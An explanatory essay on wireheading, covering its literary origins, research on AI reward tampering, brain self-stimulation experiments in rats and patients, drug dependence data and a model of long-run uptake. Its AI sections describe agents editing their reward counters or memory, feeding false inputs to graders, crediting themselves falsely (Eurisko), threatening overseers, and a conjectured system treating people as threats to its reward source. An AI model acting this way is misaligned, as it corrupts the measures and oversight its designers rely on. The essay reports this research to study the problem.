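# Wireheading: would future agents refuse direct self-stimulation of pleasure without enforced norms?

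## What is wireheading, and what would it mean to refuse it reliably?

Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward by acting directly on the mechanism that generates it, without getting the things that mechanism normally responds to. Suppose a clinic offers an implant that gives its owner the strongest pleasure a brain can feel, at the press of a button, for as long as the owner likes. The implant is safe, and the pleasure does not fade with use. Machines bring food and medical care to owners who don't want to get up. Everyone is free to accept or refuse the implant.

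No such implant exists yet, and some people would certainly decline one. It is much less clear whether they would keep declining, or whether their descendants and the AI systems they build would decline too. The reference page *Wireheading*, on the forum LessWrong, describes what general acceptance might look like, with robots feeding and maintaining a civilisation that has maximum happiness but no art, love or scientific discovery. Hedonists about welfare, who hold that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for whoever lives it, may see little wrong with that, but most other people see a catastrophe. That disagreement is about whether agents should refuse, which is a separate question from whether they would.

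### Where the word comes from

The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined "wirehead". The magazine *Galaxy* published his novella *The Organleggers*, later retitled *Death by Ecstasy*, in January 1969. In the story, a man lies dead in a locked Los Angeles apartment with a transformer plugged into the back of his head. He has apparently starved while sending current into his brain's pleasure centre. The detective suspects foul play because he cannot believe his old friend would have become a wirehead.

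Niven had in mind the laboratory rats of the 1950s that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains, but the fear predates those experiments. In *Drugs, robots and the pursuit of pleasure* (The Conversation, 2021), Moynihan and Sandberg trace it to the novelist Olaf Stapledon, who in the 1930s wrote of a civilisation brought down by skullcaps that stimulated the brain directly. In Herbert W. Franke's *The Orchid Cage* (1963), machines ordered to maximise human happiness reduce people to disembodied pleasure centres.

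The word had reached AI research by 2001. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length proposal for building benevolent machines, credited the word to Niven and defined a "wirehead AI" as one that has replaced its goal with the indicator of success. He also named a "wirehead fallacy", the idea that any sufficiently intelligent entity must value pleasure above everything else. His example of the problem, from eighteen years earlier, was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that invented its own rules of thumb and scored them by their usefulness. One new rule soon had nearly the highest score possible. Lenat and his colleagues found that whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. They eventually added a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not change.

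In a 2016 passage quoted in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), Amodei and colleagues described agents that assign themselves high reward "by fiat" and added that people often call this wireheading. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026) applied the word to artificial agents that relieved their own simulated needs but did not complete their task.

### Pleasure, reward signals and utility functions

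The word "wireheading" now has two meanings. Hedonic wireheading directly produces a pleasant feeling, or a state that functions like one. The standard example is a brain implant. In reward tampering, an artificial agent interferes with the signal or measurement it was built or trained to maximise, which need not feel good to the agent. An AI system with internal states that function like pleasure could in principle do either.

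Reward tampering is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number as a score for its behaviour, and adjusts so as to make the sum of those numbers as large as it can. The number is the reward signal. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. At each time step *t* a program computes

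*R*ₜ = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area)

and sends the result to the agent. With one diamond and no rocks in the goal area, the agent receives 1. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area. The agent, however, receives only the output of a program that typically runs on some nearby computer, and it could raise that output in several ways. It could push in another diamond. It could alter the program so that it returned a million whatever the grid looked like, or feed the program false information about the grid. The last two raise what Everitt and colleagues call the observed reward, while the intended reward, the one that tracks the designer's task, stays where it was.

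A utility function is a rule that ranks outcomes by how much an agent values them, and it need not mention any signal. Suppose one agent on the grid ranks outcomes by the number it will receive, and another ranks them by where the diamonds end up. A doctored program is valuable only to the first agent. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use this difference to propose an agent that treats the reward signal as evidence from which to learn a utility function. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that an agent that can raise its own reward signal is in the same position as the rat with the lever. The comparison is weaker for an agent with no reward signal, which has no exact counterpart to the wire.

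Human beings fit neither description neatly. The AI theorist Steve Omohundro, quoted on the *Wireheading* page, suggests thinking of pleasure as what it feels like to judge that things are going well. Brain chemicals carry that judgement, and people can manipulate those chemicals. But people may value many things besides pleasure, and some evidence suggests that the drive to repeat an act can be separate from enjoyment of it.

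### Clear cases and doubtful ones

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong tests the concept on an AI that is rewarded for increasing air pressure. The AI might rewrite its internal reward counter, modify the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what to put on the wire. It might also take over all the world's barometers and set them to record highs, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in extra air. Armstrong counts all of these as clear wireheading. If the AI instead filled the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, pressure really would rise, but the designers, who presumably wanted better weather, would be no happier. Armstrong calls this a failure of alignment, meaning that the AI does not do what its designers wanted, but he doubts that it is wireheading.

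His definition depends on the size of what the agent manipulates. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards some goal, it "manipulates some narrow measurement channel" that is meant to measure the goal but stops doing so once the agent has interfered. A counter, a wire or the air around a barometer is narrow in this sense because it is tiny compared with the atmosphere, but the carbon dioxide is too large to qualify.

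Armstrong admits that the boundary between wireheading and other behavior is not sharp. If the domes grow until they merge into one dome around the planet, a clear case of wireheading gradually becomes something that clearly isn't wireheading. One reader replied that the intermediate cases don't matter, because no reasonably simple utility function would lead an agent to build medium-sized domes. That may be true of optimal agents, but it doesn't help us decide whether building a medium-sized dome would count as wireheading.

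Armstrong also holds that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder". If the designers only ever wanted a high score, an agent that takes control of its own score has done what they wanted. Awkwardly, a convinced hedonist who presses the implant's button isn't wireheading by Armstrong's test, because the hedonist has reached the goal. Hedonic wireheading is therefore better defined only by its mechanism, as getting pleasure by acting directly on whatever generates it. This definition leaves open whether the user has made a mistake.

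In *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, Leo Gao (2022) defines wireheading more narrowly, as direct tampering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. He uses separate terms for changing the reward function, the rule that computes the signal, and for deceiving that function with false inputs, which would include the barometers. He also classes virtual reality as a false input, so a simulated life, like the one in the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, differs from a pleasure button. Reward tampering in the sense above is broader than Gao's wireheading and includes all of Armstrong's clear cases.

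### Badly written goals, ordinary pleasures and drugs

Moynihan and Sandberg use the word even more loosely. They apply it to a kitchen robot that is rewarded for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses and pours the fluid down the sink. They also apply it to an AI player in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled endlessly to collect the same items and never finished the course. But neither agent tampered with the mechanism that produced its score. Each scored highly because the score measured the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues exclude such "gaming" from reward tampering, and Armstrong thinks the boat is probably not a case of wireheading, because players are supposed to hit targets in the game.

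*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes a cleaning agent that gets more reward when it observes less dirt. The reward is stored at an address in the agent's memory. If the agent can inspect and edit that memory, it can set the reward to its highest value without cleaning up any dirt.

The two faults are worth distinguishing because they need different repairs. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, which means getting reward in ways the designer did not intend. In its example, an agent that writes summaries can earn more reward by writing better ones or by taking control of the process that grades them. A better-written goal helps when the grading rewards the wrong qualities, but not when the agent controls the grades. For that case,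 Africa and Ting want designs in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal at all.

The enjoyment of a meal or a friend's company depends on the meal or the friend, whereas the implant produces pleasure directly. Ordinary pleasure also usually fades with repetition. *Subjective functions* (2025) collects some of the psychological evidence on hedonic adaptation, the loss of response to rewarding things. Lottery winners, for example, are not in general happier than other people and take less pleasure in everyday events, and a food becomes less pleasant to people who eat it repeatedly. The implant's pleasure is stipulated not to fade.

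Some drugs mimic the brain's own pleasure signals, which is why Brian Tomasik, an essayist on the reduction of suffering, groups drug-taking with electrical stimulation as a way of faking reward. By the definition used here, taking such a drug is a partial and rather poor form of hedonic wireheading. (Gambling, which the *Wireheading* page also lists, works through bets and wins and counts only in the loosest sense of the word.) Unlike the implant, heroin desensitises its users, and *Subjective functions* cites a suggestion that addiction grows partly out of attempts to compensate. It also puts their health at risk. These are not reasons to refuse a device without such drawbacks, so the fact that most people avoid hard drugs is weak evidence about whether they would refuse the implant.

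### The question made exact

Three groups of agents could receive such an offer. The first is people much like those alive now, with better technology. The second is their altered descendants, who may have changed their own drives, bodies or lifespans. The third is AI systems, whose motives depend on design and training and might be very different from human ones.

An agent refuses to wirehead only if it can do it, knows that it can, understands what it would get, and still declines. A cleaning robot that cannot write to its own memory therefore isn't refusing. The refusal must also be the agent's own, meaning that nobody is monitoring it, threatening penalties or keeping the device out of reach. The designs that Africa and Ting recommend may well prevent reward tampering, but they do so by denying the agent access.

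"Reliably" could mean that every agent refuses, that most do, or that enough do to keep a civilisation going. These standards differ widely. A society could lose nine-tenths of its members to the implant and carry on, if the rest had children and taught them to run it. But where a single AI system holds great power, its acceptance alone could matter enormously. Moynihan and Sandberg relay the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that such a system might devote all its ability to protecting its source of reward, and might come to see people as a threat to that source.

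The length of time matters at least as much. Suppose each member of a population has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of accepting, acceptance is permanent, and no new members arrive. The share still refusing after *t* years is 0.999ᵗ, which is about 90 per cent after a century, 37 per cent after a thousand years, and roughly one in 22,000 after ten thousand years. This is not a forecast, because real rates would change and new members would arrive. Still, a refusal rate that looks excellent over one human lifetime is very weak evidence of how many would keep refusing in a population that lasts for millennia, or among agents that do not die.

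Finally, the stimulation on offer can be brief or permanent. A person might press the button for ten minutes on a Sunday and go back to work on Monday with the same aims as before. At the other extreme, *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay in favour of the practice, defines wireheads as beings who have changed their reward architecture so as to be happy all the time. There is also an intermediate case, where anyone could stop but nobody who has started wants to. Reliable refusal means refusing permanent and intermediate use. Short, reversible use counts against it only where it tends to lead to either of these.

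The question is whether enough capable agents would refuse lasting wireheading, for as long as it was offered, if they understood the offer and nobody stopped them from accepting it. Three things might keep a population from wireheading. Agents may value things other than pleasure or reward, and judge the offer by those values. Selection may favour agents who decline, if those who accept leave fewer descendants or copies, or lose resources to the rest. A society may also have an enforced norm, meaning a rule against wireheading backed by monitoring, penalties or denial of access.

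## What happens when animals and people can stimulate their own reward systems?

Rats, mice and a few people have had control of electrodes in their own brains, though nobody has built an implant whose pleasure never fades. The experiments began in 1953, when James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University in Montreal tried to stimulate a part of the rat's midbrain that controls sleep and, in one animal, hit a different nerve pathway by mistake. According to Olds's account, reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*, this rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received a mild shock to the brain. The experimenters could lead it almost anywhere by giving it a small shock for every step in the right direction. They then kept food from it for 24 hours and placed it in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms. The rat learned to go to a point halfway down the right arm where it received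 stimulation, stopped there, and never went on to the food.

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) reported on rats that could press a lever to deliver electric current to their own brains. According to SimpleStudy's study guide, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, four rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the forebrain, spent 75 to 92 per cent of their time responding, compared with 6 to 21 per cent when the current was off. The first rat to try the lever pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. One free shock was enough to start it pressing again.

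### Where the electrode sits

The effect varies enormously across the brain. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes an experiment with 76 electrodes placed throughout the midbrain and forebrain. Rats worked to stimulate 36 of the sites and avoided stimulation at 11, and the other 29 had no effect on their motivation. A rat that got nothing for pressing the pedal still stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay beneath the only opening in the box. With an electrode in the most effective part of the midbrain, the rate reached 7,000 an hour. Rates of about 5,000 were common at the back of the hypothalamus, a structure at the base of the brain that helps to regulate hunger. Near the front of the brain, the rate could be as low as 200.

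Olds measured the strength of the drive for brain stimulation by making rats cross an electrified grid after every three stimulations to get three more. He raised the shock until they stopped crossing. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours endured for food. He judged that the drive was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as 24 hours' hunger.

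Whether the rats became sated also depended on where the electrode was placed. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had the lever for only one hour a day, but spread the same number of presses over 24 hours when it had the lever all day. The imagined implant resembles the hypothalamic electrode more than the septal one, whose effect was closer to an ordinary pleasure that wears off.

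An animal that presses a lever tirelessly does not necessarily want as much stimulation as it can get. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) used optogenetics, which makes chosen brain cells respond to light. Mice pressed a lever to turn on a laser that activated cells releasing dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and learning. Unlike pressing for food, this pressing did not decline with satiation. But when the researchers changed the number of presses needed for each burst of light, the mice changed their pace, as if to hold the rate of stimulation near some preferred level. *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* shows something similar for two rats, each with two levers that delivered stimulation. One lever slightly raised the current for the next press and the other lowered it. By switching between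 them, the rats kept the current within fairly narrow bounds for four and six hours.

A rat that wanted the maximum would have used only the lever that raised the current. But the rats may have stopped at a moderate level because the equipment was crude. Olds found that a stronger current spreads to cells further from the electrode, and in some parts of the brain those cells make stimulation unpleasant. A more precise implant might avoid them, which would give its user less reason to stop at a moderate level.

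### The rats that starved

In Routtenberg and Lindy's *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (1965), rats had one lever for food and another for stimulation, but only for a limited time each day, and they had no other chance to eat. Some spent so much of that time on stimulation that they starved. This experiment is the source of the claim, common in popular accounts, that rats will press the lever until they starve to death. Jessica Taylor's student essay *Wireheading: Towards a Consumer Market?* (2012) repeats the claim without qualification.

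Two years later, Routtenberg and Kuznesof got much the same result without an electrode. They gave ten rats a running wheel and one hour a day to eat. The rats ran more and more and steadily lost weight, and within 14 days the experimenters had to remove all ten. Since a running wheel isn't usually thought of as an irresistible pleasure, the feeding schedule probably caused much of the harm in both experiments.

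In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues (2015) studied rats with unrestricted access to food. They stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a tract that carries many of the brain's dopamine fibres, continuously for three to six weeks in 12 rats. Another four rats had electrodes but no current. The stimulated rats ate about a quarter less for up to 20 days and lost 4 to 6 per cent of their weight, then regained it while the current was still on. They explored their cages much more at first, and showed no lasting abnormality on tests of anxiety or despair.

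Furlanetti and colleagues go too far when they write that these results "unambiguously refute" the idea that the reward of stimulation outweighs the need to eat. The experimenters controlled the current, and the rats never had to choose between it and food. The experiment does show that constant stimulation of a reward pathway need not abolish hunger or ordinary activity. If that held for people, an implant that was always on might interfere with life less than one with a button, because people wouldn't spend time pressing it.

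*Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (McMurray, Conway and Roitman, 2017) reports an experiment in which rats chose directly between stimulation and food. Five rats, kept at about 90 per cent of their normal weight, chose 100 times per session between half a second of stimulation and one or two sugar pellets. The electrodes were in the lateral hypothalamus, where rats in earlier experiments had pressed most persistently. The stimulation ranged from barely rewarding to just below the strength at which an animal's pressing stopped increasing. At every strength the rats either preferred the sugar or showed no clear preference, and if anything they chose sugar more often as the session went on.

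This is almost the reverse of what the rat in the T-maze did. The study used only five animals, and its design may have favoured the sugar because a five-second pause followed each choice. A rat with a free lever can stimulate itself once or twice a second, and this rapid repetition may be much of the attraction. Still, the animals preferred sugar when the two rewards came one at a time, even though the same kind of electrode can keep a rat stimulating itself all day.

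### Why some animals persist

Individuals can also respond differently under the same conditions. In *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (2018), Pascoli and colleagues let mice stimulate their own dopamine neurons with light, then made them endure an electric shock to continue. Only a fraction persevered, although the mice were genetically identical, according to Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018). Christian Lüscher, one of the researchers, left the reason to future work, but the team suggested that each animal's experiences might have altered how its genes worked.

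A newer experiment has found part of the reason some mice keep stimulating themselves despite punishment. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained mice to poke their noses into a hole for three seconds of laser stimulation to their dopamine neurons. Then, for three days, every third stimulation came with a mild shock to the feet. Some mice quickly cut down and others carried on. Before the shocks, both groups had worked about equally hard when each stimulation required more and more pokes, so the persistent mice did not seem to want the laser more. But their superior colliculus, a midbrain region involved in defence against threats, responded less to the shock. When the researchers suppressed activity there in mice that had cut down, those mice began to tolerate the shocks. Activating the region in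 persistent mice reduced their self-stimulation.

With cocaine, only a minority of mice persisted despite punishment. *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* reports on 35 mice that had learned to give themselves the drug and then received a shock with every third dose. Eight kept going, and the other 27 were sensitive to the punishment. The shocks gave those mice a reason to stop, which the safe implant would not. These experiments show which animals tolerate a drawback, but not how many would ever stop if stimulation had none.

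### Patients with electrodes

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, put electrodes into the brains of 26 severely ill psychiatric patients between 1950 and 1952, according to Taylor's essay, which relies on a popular book from 1986. When he stimulated the septal area of a severely depressed woman, she said he must be "hitting some goody place". He later gave some patients a device to stimulate themselves. According to the essay, one depressed man pressed it 1,500 times an hour until the staff took it away. In his own 1972 paper, however, Heath reported that one patient pressed 1,500 times in a three-hour session, or about once every seven seconds.

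That patient, whom Heath called B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and a long history of suicidal depression. He reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, and pleaded for a few more presses whenever the session ended. Heath also used the stimulation to try to make him heterosexual, and arranged for him to have sex with a female prostitute. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) calls this one of the more distasteful episodes in the history of gay conversion therapy. The psychologist Alan Baumeister, who reviewed the Tulane programme in 2000, concluded that it had no scientific or clinical justification and was dubious even by the standards of its time.

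The ethical failings also weaken the evidence. Heath selected very sick people, operated on them without good clinical grounds, and judged the results himself. He remarked that people "don't self-stimulate constantly" as long as they feel good, and that only depressed people respond strongly. Taylor infers from this that healthy people would not become compulsive users. That may be right, but Heath's remark is only an impression, and his patients were far from healthy.

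*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. According to Mind Hacks, at her worst she used it all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get more current. The stimulation never brought her to orgasm, but it did cause episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. During the two years of heavy use, she also had attacks of anxiety and periods of almost complete inactivity.

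She sometimes begged others to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back. So she could judge that she ought to stop and still be unable to. Taylor notes that the woman had a history of addiction. Her case shows that this can happen to a person, but we can't tell from one case how often it would.

More than 150,000 people have since received deep brain stimulators, mostly for movement disorders, and reports of compulsive use remain rare. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who in 2005 found that switching his device on and off gave him a "morphine-like" sensation that he came to enjoy. In 2012 Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins discussed a German patient whose obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety were being treated with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. His symptoms were under control, but he asked for a higher setting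 so that he could feel happier for a few weeks. His doctor refused. Low rates of misuse are weak evidence of what patients would do if they controlled the stimulation themselves, because most electrodes aren't in places that produce pleasure and doctors usually limit the settings.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach have argued that compulsive pressing need not be evidence of enormous pleasure, because the brain has separable processes for wanting, the drive to obtain something, and liking, the pleasure of having it. The two usually occur together, but an addict can crave a drug that has stopped giving much enjoyment.

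Rats can't report pleasure, but like human babies, they lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Researchers use these expressions to measure liking, and measure wanting by how hard the animal works. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015), which Kringelbach co-wrote, describes small "hotspots" found by this method in the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum, where stimulation can increase liking. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge describes the liking circuits as small and fragile, and the wanting circuits, where dopamine is central, as robust. An electrode placed without special care is therefore more likely to produce wanting than liking.

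In 1991 Berridge and the psychologist Elliot Valenstein used electrodes to stimulate the lateral hypothalamus in rats, and tested whether food tasted better to them while the current was on. The stimulation made the rats eat eagerly, but their faces showed no more liking for sugar than before and, if anything, more disgust.

*The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, published in 2020 by Berridge's laboratory, reports an odder result. The researchers switched on cells in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever a rat met a particular object. For some rats the object was a rod that gave painful shocks, and these rats repeatedly returned to it and shocked themselves. It's hard to believe that they enjoyed the rod, and the stimulation alone wasn't much of a reward for most rats, since only 7 of 29 worked for it consistently. Yet the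 rod and the stimulation together produced behaviour that an observer could easily mistake for enjoyment.

Berridge and Kringelbach suspect that B-19's electrodes also made him want more stimulation without giving him much pleasure. He did speak of pleasure, so he probably felt some of both. The woman with the thalamic electrode clearly had pleasant sensations too, but she was anxious and inactive for two years, so her life as a whole was probably not very pleasant.

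The distinction between pleasure and craving makes it harder to predict who would keep using an implant. An implant that gave great pleasure and no craving might be easy to stop using. If it instead gave modest pleasure and an irresistible craving, someone who accepted it for the pleasure would keep using it because of the craving. Even a convinced hedonist would have grounds to refuse that implant. No experiment has yet tested a device that gives an animal or a person intense, lasting pleasure and nothing else.

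### What drug users do

Drugs are a much cruder way to stimulate the reward system, but hundreds of millions of people have tried them. In 1994 Anthony, Warner and Kessler used a survey of about 8,000 Americans to estimate what share of people who had ever used a drug had become dependent on it. The share was 32 per cent for tobacco, 23 per cent for heroin, 17 per cent for cocaine, 15 per cent for alcohol and 9 per cent for cannabis. These figures exclude people who never tried the drug. The great majority of people have never tried heroin, partly because the law makes trying it risky.

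Most dependence ends eventually. Using another large American survey, Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated in 2011 that half of those dependent on cocaine would be in remission about 5 years after their dependence began. For cannabis the figure was 6 years, for alcohol 14 and for nicotine 26. These figures somewhat overstate recovery, because household surveys miss people who have died, are in prison or have no home. Nicotine, the slowest of these drugs to give up, offers only a mild pleasure and lets its users hold down a job.

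The best-known evidence on heroin comes from American soldiers in Vietnam, where the drug was cheap, pure and easy to find. The sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues interviewed about 900 men who came home in September 1971, and found that roughly one enlisted man in five had been addicted there. Within three years of their return, only 12 per cent of the addicted men had relapsed into addiction, even briefly. Part of the reason is that heroin was more expensive and weaker at home, and the army had tested the men's urine and delayed the return of those who failed until they were clean. But about half the formerly addicted men used heroin again in the United States, and most of those did not become addicted again. They had left a war and returned to jobs, and to families and friends who mostly did not use the drug.

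Whether laboratory animals choose a drug also depends on the alternatives. In *Intense sweetness surpasses cocaine reward*, Lenoir and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. About 94 per cent preferred the sweet water. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, Venniro and colleagues (2018) offered rats a choice between a drug and a minute with another rat. The rats, including those that had shown signs of addiction, overwhelmingly chose company. There are exceptions, such as the result reported in *Rats choose alcohol over social reward in an operant choice procedure* (Marchant and colleagues, 2023).

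If a safe implant caused dependence at the same rate as heroin, more than three-quarters of the people who tried it would not become dependent. The rate could easily be higher, because the implant would have none of the drawbacks that lead many people to give up drugs. It might also be lower for people with rewarding lives, if the veterans and the rats are a guide, and the same technology would probably improve many of the alternatives to the implant.

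The delay before a reward could matter more than either. Venniro and colleagues found that the rats' preference for company weakened when they had to wait for it. Children, friendships and careers can take years to reward the effort people put into them, while the implant would give pleasure immediately.

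## Why do some expect a capable or long-lived population to take it up?

Most people never try heroin, and most of those who do never become dependent on it. The argument that a long-lived population would nevertheless end up wireheading can grant both facts, because it doesn't need a strong temptation. A weak one is enough if it keeps coming back. The argument runs as follows:

1. Wireheading becomes cheap and safe, and anyone who wants it can have it.
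2. The temptation recurs, so an agent that refuses this year has to refuse again next year.
3. Every year, some of the agents that have refused so far accept.
4. Few of those that accept ever return.
5. Therefore, given enough time, nearly every agent will have accepted.

The premises come from several writers between 1986 and 2018, none of whom did the arithmetic.

### Minsky, Clark, Miller and Turchin

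Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that if people could deliberately seize control of their pleasure systems, they could have the pleasure of success without accomplishing anything, and "that would be the end of everything". He thought two things stood in the way. Pleasures wear off as people get bored with repetition, and people can't see much of their own mental machinery or easily change the parts they might most want to change. Neither obstacle depends on people choosing to refuse, and better technology could remove both.

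Minsky also had a reason to think that people who took up wireheading would not give it up. You can reverse an ordinary change of mind if it turns out badly, but he warned that once you have changed your ideals of what you ought to be like, "nothing is left to turn you back".

In October 1998 a member of the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology, asked the others to imagine a machine worn on the head that gives instant, safe pleasure beyond anything its owner has felt before. John Clark, another member, answered that this might be why nobody has found any aliens. Legg (1998) quoted Clark's post in a reply, *Re: Mind machines, a badly neglected topic?* Clark also worried that people who could edit their goals and emotions at will could replace a difficult ambition with an easy one, or make themselves feel intense pride without accomplishing anything. If they thought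 this was a stupid idea, they could edit that opinion too. Each change would make the next one easier to approve of, and Clark doubted that any complex mechanism could cope with this feedback loop, "not even Jupiter brains" (hypothetical computers the size of planets).

In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* (2007), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller moved the argument from pleasure machines to entertainment. He points out that evolved minds pursue cues that used to go with reproductive success, such as tasty food and attractive mates, rather than reproductive success itself. Technology is better at faking these cues than at supplying the real thing, and the fakes can be easier to get. Watching a sitcom, for example, takes much less effort than having friends. Miller calls this the "Great Temptation" and suspects that every technological species goes through it. He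 thinks most of them die out gradually as they devote more to their pleasures and less to their children.

Miller's evidence is thin. He treats a list of the top patent recipients, including IBM, Canon and Hitachi, as a sign that most invention now concerns virtual entertainment, although these companies also make printers, business computers and trains. Most of his examples also aren't wireheading in the strict sense, since a computer game reaches the player's pleasure system through sight, sound and some skill. But if he is right about games, a device that stimulated pleasure directly would presumably be even more tempting.

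Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, consider wireheading as a possible global catastrophe. They expect stimulation to become stronger, cheaper and easier to get, and they list the features that would let a "super-drug" threaten a whole civilisation. It would be simple to use and would ideally require no materials, only knowledge that people can pass on. Users would have a motive to share it, each dose would lead towards a higher one, and the harm would be slow to show. An ideology that justified using it would add to the threat. However, they think it very unlikely that reward stimulation alone would cause human extinction. At worst, they expect it to help bring down a society that has other troubles, by lowering birth rates and leading people to neglect themselves.

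### How a small risk adds up

The basic model extends the earlier example of a one-in-a-thousand chance per year. If every agent has the same annual chance *p* of accepting, acceptance is permanent and no new agents arrive, the share still refusing after *t* years is

(1 − *p*)ᵗ

If *p* is 0.1 per cent, a population of ten billion would have about 450,000 refusers left after 10,000 years. After about 23,000 years, the expected number falls below one.

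A weaker temptation only delays this. If *p* is one in a million, 99 per cent still refuse after 10,000 years, but only 37 per cent after a million. The argument is appealing because, if its premises are true, overestimating the temptation by a factor of a thousand doesn't change the outcome, only makes it take a thousand times longer.

The argument also depends on how long the agents live. Someone with a 0.1 per cent chance of accepting wireheading each year has about an 8 per cent chance of accepting it over 80 years, but will almost certainly accept it over 10,000. When people have ordinary lifespans, their children start out as refusers, so the argument needs a further assumption, such as a temptation that grows from one generation to the next.

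The conclusion also depends on every agent having some chance of accepting, every year, for ever. Small changes to the assumptions lead to very different shares of the population that are not wireheading:

| Assumption | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 0.1% annual chance of accepting, permanently | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.0045% |
| As above, but 5% of agents have no chance of accepting | 91.0% | 39.9% | 5.0% |
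| Everyone has some chance, but it varies widely around an average of 0.1% | 90.9% | 50% | 9.1% |
| Everyone's chance starts at 0.1% and halves every century | 93.0% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Everyone has a 0.1% chance, and 1% of users return each year | 93.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

If 5 per cent of people are immune, the share of refusers after t years is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.999ᵗ, which never falls below 5 per cent. After 10,000 years, 500 million of the original ten billion would still refuse, more than a thousand times as many as in the basic model. Miller describes people who might be immune in this way. He thinks that differences in personality, partly inherited, could let some families resist the Great Temptation, and that their descendants would develop a horror of virtual entertainment, drugs and contraception. He sees early examples in religious fundamentalists and campaigners against consumerism.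 Selection may not favour such people, but the calculation assumes only that they exist and remain immune.

The decline in the share of agents still refusing can slow down even if nobody is completely immune, because the most easily tempted give in first. Suppose agents' annual chances of giving in follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.001, so that many are very low and a few are high. The share still refusing after t years is then 1/(1 + 0.001*t), which tends to zero but is still about 0.1 per cent after a million years.

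If people can return, the outcome depends on how the two rates compare. Let *r* be the chance that a user gives up wireheading in a given year. The share of the population that is not wireheading settles at

*r* / (*p* + *r*)

With *p* at 0.1 per cent and *r* at 1 per cent, nearly everyone would try wireheading eventually, but about 91 per cent of the population would not be using it at any one time. Among Americans dependent on cocaine, about half were in remission within five years, or roughly 13 per cent a year. If people left the implant at that rate, more than 99 per cent of the population would be free of it at any time. They would probably leave it less often, because cocaine's expense and damage to health give its users extra reasons to quit. If *p* stayed at 0.1 per cent, *r* would have to be about one in 100,000 a year for 99 per cent of the population to be wireheading.

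After the first century, between 90 and 94 per cent of each of these populations are not wireheading. After 10,000 years, that share ranges from almost zero to nine-tenths. So a society that had lived with the implant for a hundred years could not predict its future just by counting refusers. It would also need to know why they refused and how often users came back.

### Would it be cheap and safe, and would it keep tempting people?

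Deep brain stimulation is the closest thing today to the implant. Turchin and Denkenberger put its cost at $30,000 to $50,000, with about a 3 per cent risk of bleeding in the brain and a 3 to 5 per cent risk of infection. Few people would accept that just for pleasure. But they describe several ways to avoid surgery, including injectable electronics and magnetic fields focused from outside the skull. Drugs could also become easier to make. In 2015 scientists engineered a yeast that produces the opioid hydrocodone. Human minds copied onto computers might have direct access to their own reward systems. These possibilities are speculative, but the argument covers thousands of years, and it would be surprising if nobody made stimulation cheap in that time.

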